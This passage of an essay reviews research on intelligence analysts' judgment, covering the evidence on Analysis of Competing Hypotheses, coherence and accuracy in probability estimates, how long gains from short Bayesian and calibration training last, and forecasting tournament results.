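A 2017 review of structured techniques by Stephen Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted. Most of the studies were small or lacked a suitable comparison group, and almost none measured accuracy. They instead tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and the results were mixed. One experiment found a reduction among non-analysts but none among analysts.

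A better argument for ACH, independent of accuracy scores, is that it lets others check an analyst's reasoning. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, points out that a structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can review, compare and revise as events develop. A reader of an ACH table can see which evidence the analyst counted against each hypothesis and can dispute those judgments. The better usefulness ratings in the 2018 experiment fit this view of ACH as an aid to examining evidence.

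But a table can provide that record without ACH's scoring rule. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a 2024 study, suggests that analysts may do better with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of the standard layout.

Defenders of ACH also say that real intelligence problems are much messier than four tribes with known percentages. Mandel and colleagues agree, but see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should work on a hard one. Their reply is persuasive about weighing evidence, but less so about the earlier step of listing hypotheses. Analysts using ACH start by listing every plausible hypothesis, which might keep them from overlooking one. In the tribe and graffiti problems, the experimenters supplied the complete list, so ACH could not help with that step.

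### Coherence as a stand-in for accuracy

Much of this research, like the 2015 experiment, scores coherence. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) treat coherence as a separate standard from accuracy in *How generalizable is good judgment?* Researchers have to measure whether people who do well on one also do well on the other, and several early studies found no clear link.

In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) looked for this relationship among 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts. Participants estimated how often certain combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals of three cards, and answered matching questions about coloured balls. Each set of questions covered three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur, so the estimates should have summed to 1,000.

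Accurate answers are automatically coherent, so measuring coherence and accuracy on the same answers would have guaranteed some correlation. To avoid this, the researchers compared coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another. Of the 30 correlations they calculated for each group, 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts. None was significantly negative. The experts did better on both measures, but poker experience didn't explain the link between them, since it also appeared among novices.

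Zhu and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies failed to find a link between coherence and accuracy. One study of 125 economists found a correlation of −0.06 between the two in judgments of prostate cancer risk. Zhu and colleagues' model of how people estimate probabilities implies that a study of that design would detect a real link only about 21% of the time.

Card probabilities are fixed and calculable, unlike the chance of a coup. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu, Mandel and colleagues (2019) report that judges' coherence was related to their accuracy in an experiment that included forecasts, and that coherentization always improved accuracy. Coherence is therefore a reasonable but imperfect sign of an accurate judge.

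Teaching someone to be coherent won't necessarily make that person accurate. Zhu and colleagues suspect that ability or motivation underlies both coherence and accuracy, and a short lesson on additivity may not change either cause. Even coherentization can leave the average error unchanged. It turns the incoherent answer to the insurgent problem, 90% and 40%, into 75% and 25%. This reduces the squared error, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do, but the average absolute error remains 55 points.

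## Whether gains from short training last and carry over to forecasting

Mandel's experiment had no delayed test, but other researchers have taught similar problems to students and tested them again after weeks or months.

### How much students keep

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer gave students one session with a computer tutorial, lasting one to two hours. Some students learned to turn percentages into counts, using either a tree or a grid in which each square stands for one case. Others learned to put the percentages into Bayes' theorem. Students taught with trees or grids kept their gains for five weeks to three months, while the gains from the formula faded.

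Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* reports much the same result with 113 students. Those who had learned the formula did as well right after the lesson as those who had learned with tables, grids or trees, but four weeks later they solved fewer problems than the other students. An immediate test like Mandel's would not have shown this difference.

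The more recent trial of 515 law and medical students also measured how much students improve without teaching. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, randomly assigned the students to one of four courses, each about half an hour long, or to no course. The test problems gave percentages and no diagram, with base rates from 0.5% to 50%, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the exact answer.

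| Course | Correct before | Correct after | Correct about 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Tree with percentages, as taught in schools | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

These figures are sums of coefficients from the paper's statistical models, which assume every group started with the same score. They apply to a student with average school results in mathematics.

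A double tree starts like Mandel's tree but then regroups the same people by test result alone. One box shows all 450 who test positive, so the reader doesn't have to remember to add 90 and 360. A unit square shows each group as an area proportional to its size, which is hard to draw when the base rate is 0.5%.

Students who took no course improved by 11 points, probably through practice, since the second test repeated two problems from the first. But every course raised scores much more than practice alone in the short term, and the double-tree course kept most of its advantage after eight weeks. It was also the only course whose immediate benefit hardly depended on students' earlier mathematics grades, which could matter for a class like Mandel's junior course.

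In the study by Steib and colleagues, the three courses with diagrams reduced the inverse fallacy more than the course with counts alone, which did about as well as no course. This supports Mandel's choice of a diagram, although Steib and colleagues did not test the kind he used, an ordinary tree of counts.

Remembering the diagram was not enough to keep scores from falling. Eight weeks later, 78% of the students who had learned the school tree could still draw it, but their scores had dropped by about 20 points. Only half of the double-tree group still drew their diagram with counts, but the group remained the most accurate.

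### Supplying the counts instead

An agency could also skip the training and ask whoever supplies the statistics to give them as counts. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in 577 medical students. The students answered one question in percentages and one in counts, took an hour's training in building and using trees of counts, and then answered the same two questions again.

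| | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Question in percentages | 36% | 64% |
| Question in counts | 68% | 89% |

With training, students working from percentages did about as well as untrained students working from counts. Training combined with counts worked best. There was no untrained group and no delayed test. The percentage question asked for the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red, when 20% of mushrooms are red, 20% of red ones are poisonous and 5% of the rest are. The correct answer is 50%, so a student who simply guessed "fifty-fifty" got it right, which may have inflated the 36%.

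Counts also don't help people who don't use them, as Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss showed in a 2018 article. Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues included it in their 2019 collection, *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. The article starts from the finding that only 24% of people solve Bayesian problems even when they receive counts. Many of its participants had turned the counts back into percentages, which made the calculation harder. Training could therefore still be useful when the statistics are already in the best format.

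Training on simple problems can carry over to harder ones. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, taught people to use counts on problems with one piece of evidence and two hypotheses. Participants then correctly answered 81% of problems with two pieces of evidence and 40% of problems in which a single piece of evidence could take three values.

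But the trees soon become unmanageable. With two hypotheses and ten yes-or-no items of evidence, the bottom row has 2,048 boxes. Mandel tested ACH on a problem with four tribes and twelve characteristics, which would need 4 × 2¹², or 16,384. An analyst could draw only the branches that match the detained man, but would then usually have to assume that the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

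### A calibration course for working analysts

All these problems have a calculable answer. Analysts more often have to judge how sure they are of something they only partly know. The relevant skill is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. When a well-calibrated analyst gives statements an 80% chance of being true, about 80% of them are.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial calibration course on 70 Canadian analysts with five years' experience on average. The course, from Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours online and includes six practice tests, with feedback after each. One of the analysts' organisations had already used it and wanted to know whether it worked.

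The course teaches two main techniques. In the equivalent bet test, someone who claims to be 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000: being right, or spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure until the two bets look equally good. In the premortem, trainees assume that their answer is wrong, explain why it might be, and adjust it. For range estimates, the course also tells them to start with extremely wide ranges.

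Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts about a week before the course and usually one day after it. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements about which of two large cities had more people, and analysts gave their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For another 20 questions, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. A well-calibrated analyst's ranges should contain the true figure about 18 times in 20.

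| | Confidence before | Correct before | Confidence after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range estimates | 90% | about 38% | 90% | about 74% |
| True-or-false statements | about 70% | 80% | about 62% | 76% |

(The approximate figures are worked back from the paper's averages and test statistics.)

The analysts began far too confident in their ranges and improved a great deal. They began underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made this worse (p = 0.003). Their accuracy on those statements didn't change significantly, so they mainly became less confident in their answers.

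Kelly and Mandel infer that the course lowered analysts' confidence in general and did not make them better at monitoring their own knowledge. Better self-monitoring should have raised confidence where it was too low. People who improved on one task should also have improved on the other, but the two improvements were unrelated (a correlation of −0.06).

I find the first argument much stronger than the second. The analysts who became more cautious about ranges did not tend to become more cautious about the statements; the correlation between the two shifts in bias was −0.10. If the course had simply made some analysts more cautious than others, that correlation should have been positive. Perhaps the analysts learned a specific rule, "make your ranges wider", along with a little general caution. A wider range contains the true figure more often but gives the reader less information.

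A downward shift is unsurprising given the course content. Trainees are told that most people are overconfident, and the course tables include two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. In the premortem, trainees look only for reasons to doubt an answer. Kelly and Mandel object that intelligence agencies often make the same assumption and warn analysts about overconfidence without first measuring whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

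Not all analysts are overconfident. Kelly and Mandel cite work by Mandel and Alan Barnes on more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian strategic analysts, which were underconfident overall. The analysts were most underconfident where they were likely to face the most pressure to answer for their forecasts. An early American study found slight overconfidence in forecasts of military events. A warning against overconfidence could have helped the American analysts but made the Canadians' forecasts even vaguer. An agency that knows whether its analysts tend to be overconfident or underconfident can also correct their forecasts mathematically afterwards, without retraining anyone.

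The experiment had no untrained group, so practice may account for some of the change. Questions about city populations are also very different from forecasts. However, the true-or-false format is closer to analysts' normal work than the ranges are, and the course hurt performance in that format.

### Training scored on real events

The best evidence that short training can improve forecasts comes from tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran over four years. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, and the organisers scored these forecasts once the outcomes were known. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports on training within one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. Some of its forecasters received less than an hour of training, and a control group received none.

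The measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 80% for an event scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the event happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says fifty-fifty scores 0.5.

The trained forecasters' scores were a modest 6% to 11% better than the control group's. If a forecaster's score improves by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36, their forecast on a typical question goes from about 45 percentage points away from the truth to about 42. But the questions were real and varied, and the benefit recurred from year to year.

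The tournament training had little in common with Mandel's lesson. It taught forecasters to look for comparison classes (similar past situations that show how often a kind of event happens), update forecasts as news arrives, use statistical models and review past mistakes. Mandel's trainees received every percentage they needed and learned how to combine them, whereas the tournament forecasters had to find a base rate themselves. For example, a forecaster asked whether a president will lose office within a year might count how many presidents in similar trouble did, a task in which choosing the cases matters more than the arithmetic.

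The forecasters learned all this as a package, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which parts helped. The forecasters were also volunteers who gave numerical answers and found out how they had done. Kelly and Mandel say analysts seldom get that kind of feedback.

### Evidence without percentages

Someone could measure every number that Mandel's lesson needs for an explosive-residue test, but there is no population of 1,000 similar cases to put at the top of a tree when the evidence is foreign troops moving to a border. An analyst can still guess that such a movement is twice as likely if war is coming, but the tree will then combine guesses, and its neat counts may lead readers to mistake those guesses for data.

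The theorem in its usual form also assumes that the evidence is certain. Suppose the analyst is only 90% sure that the laboratory reported a positive test rather than a negative one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed weighting the answer for each test result by the probability of that result, which gives 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 18%. The lesson does not cover this correction, which is small here but grows as the report becomes less reliable.

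In his 2014 critique of textbook problems, Mandel also described an experiment with Joseph Williams that presented evidence piece by piece, as it usually arrives in life. People saw 20 patients one at a time, each with or without a virus and with or without an illness, and then judged how likely the illness was given the virus. They overestimated low probabilities, underestimated high ones, and gave weight to patients who had no bearing on the question. They did not have to convert percentages, so it is not clear that a lesson in doing so would have helped. Mandel also wanted more discussion of whether departing from Bayes' theorem is always irrational, since two people with the same information can reasonably start from different beliefs.

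A further obstacle is that Western intelligence agencies usually express probabilities in words. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early analysis, asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia in 1951. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2015) advise agencies to use numbers where they can.

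Mandel holds that probability judgments expressed in words should be coherent too, but vague words hide most violations. If "serious possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, an analyst can say that both an invasion and no invasion are serious possibilities without breaking any rule of probability.

Current proposals try to bring analysts' work closer to the tournaments. In their May 2026 paper for RAND, a US research organisation, Stebbins and colleagues recommend adding forecasting methods to the techniques analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which colleagues argue from an adversary's point of view. The forecasting methods include stating uncertainty in numbers and designing questions carefully. For example, answers to "Will country X's troops cross the border by 1 June?" can be scored, unlike answers to "Is the situation deteriorating?"

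They present forecasting as a complement to established techniques. This probably makes it easier for agencies to accept, but it also leaves those techniques in place whether or not they improve accuracy. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a five-step method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, instead divides the work among subject experts, forecasters, project managers and the people who will use the results, so an agency would not need to make every analyst a good forecaster.

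Either approach would need scores to show whether it worked. At a National Academies workshop, the psychologist Barbara Mellers said that without a numerical measure of accuracy, the intelligence community could not judge new analytic tools or training methods.
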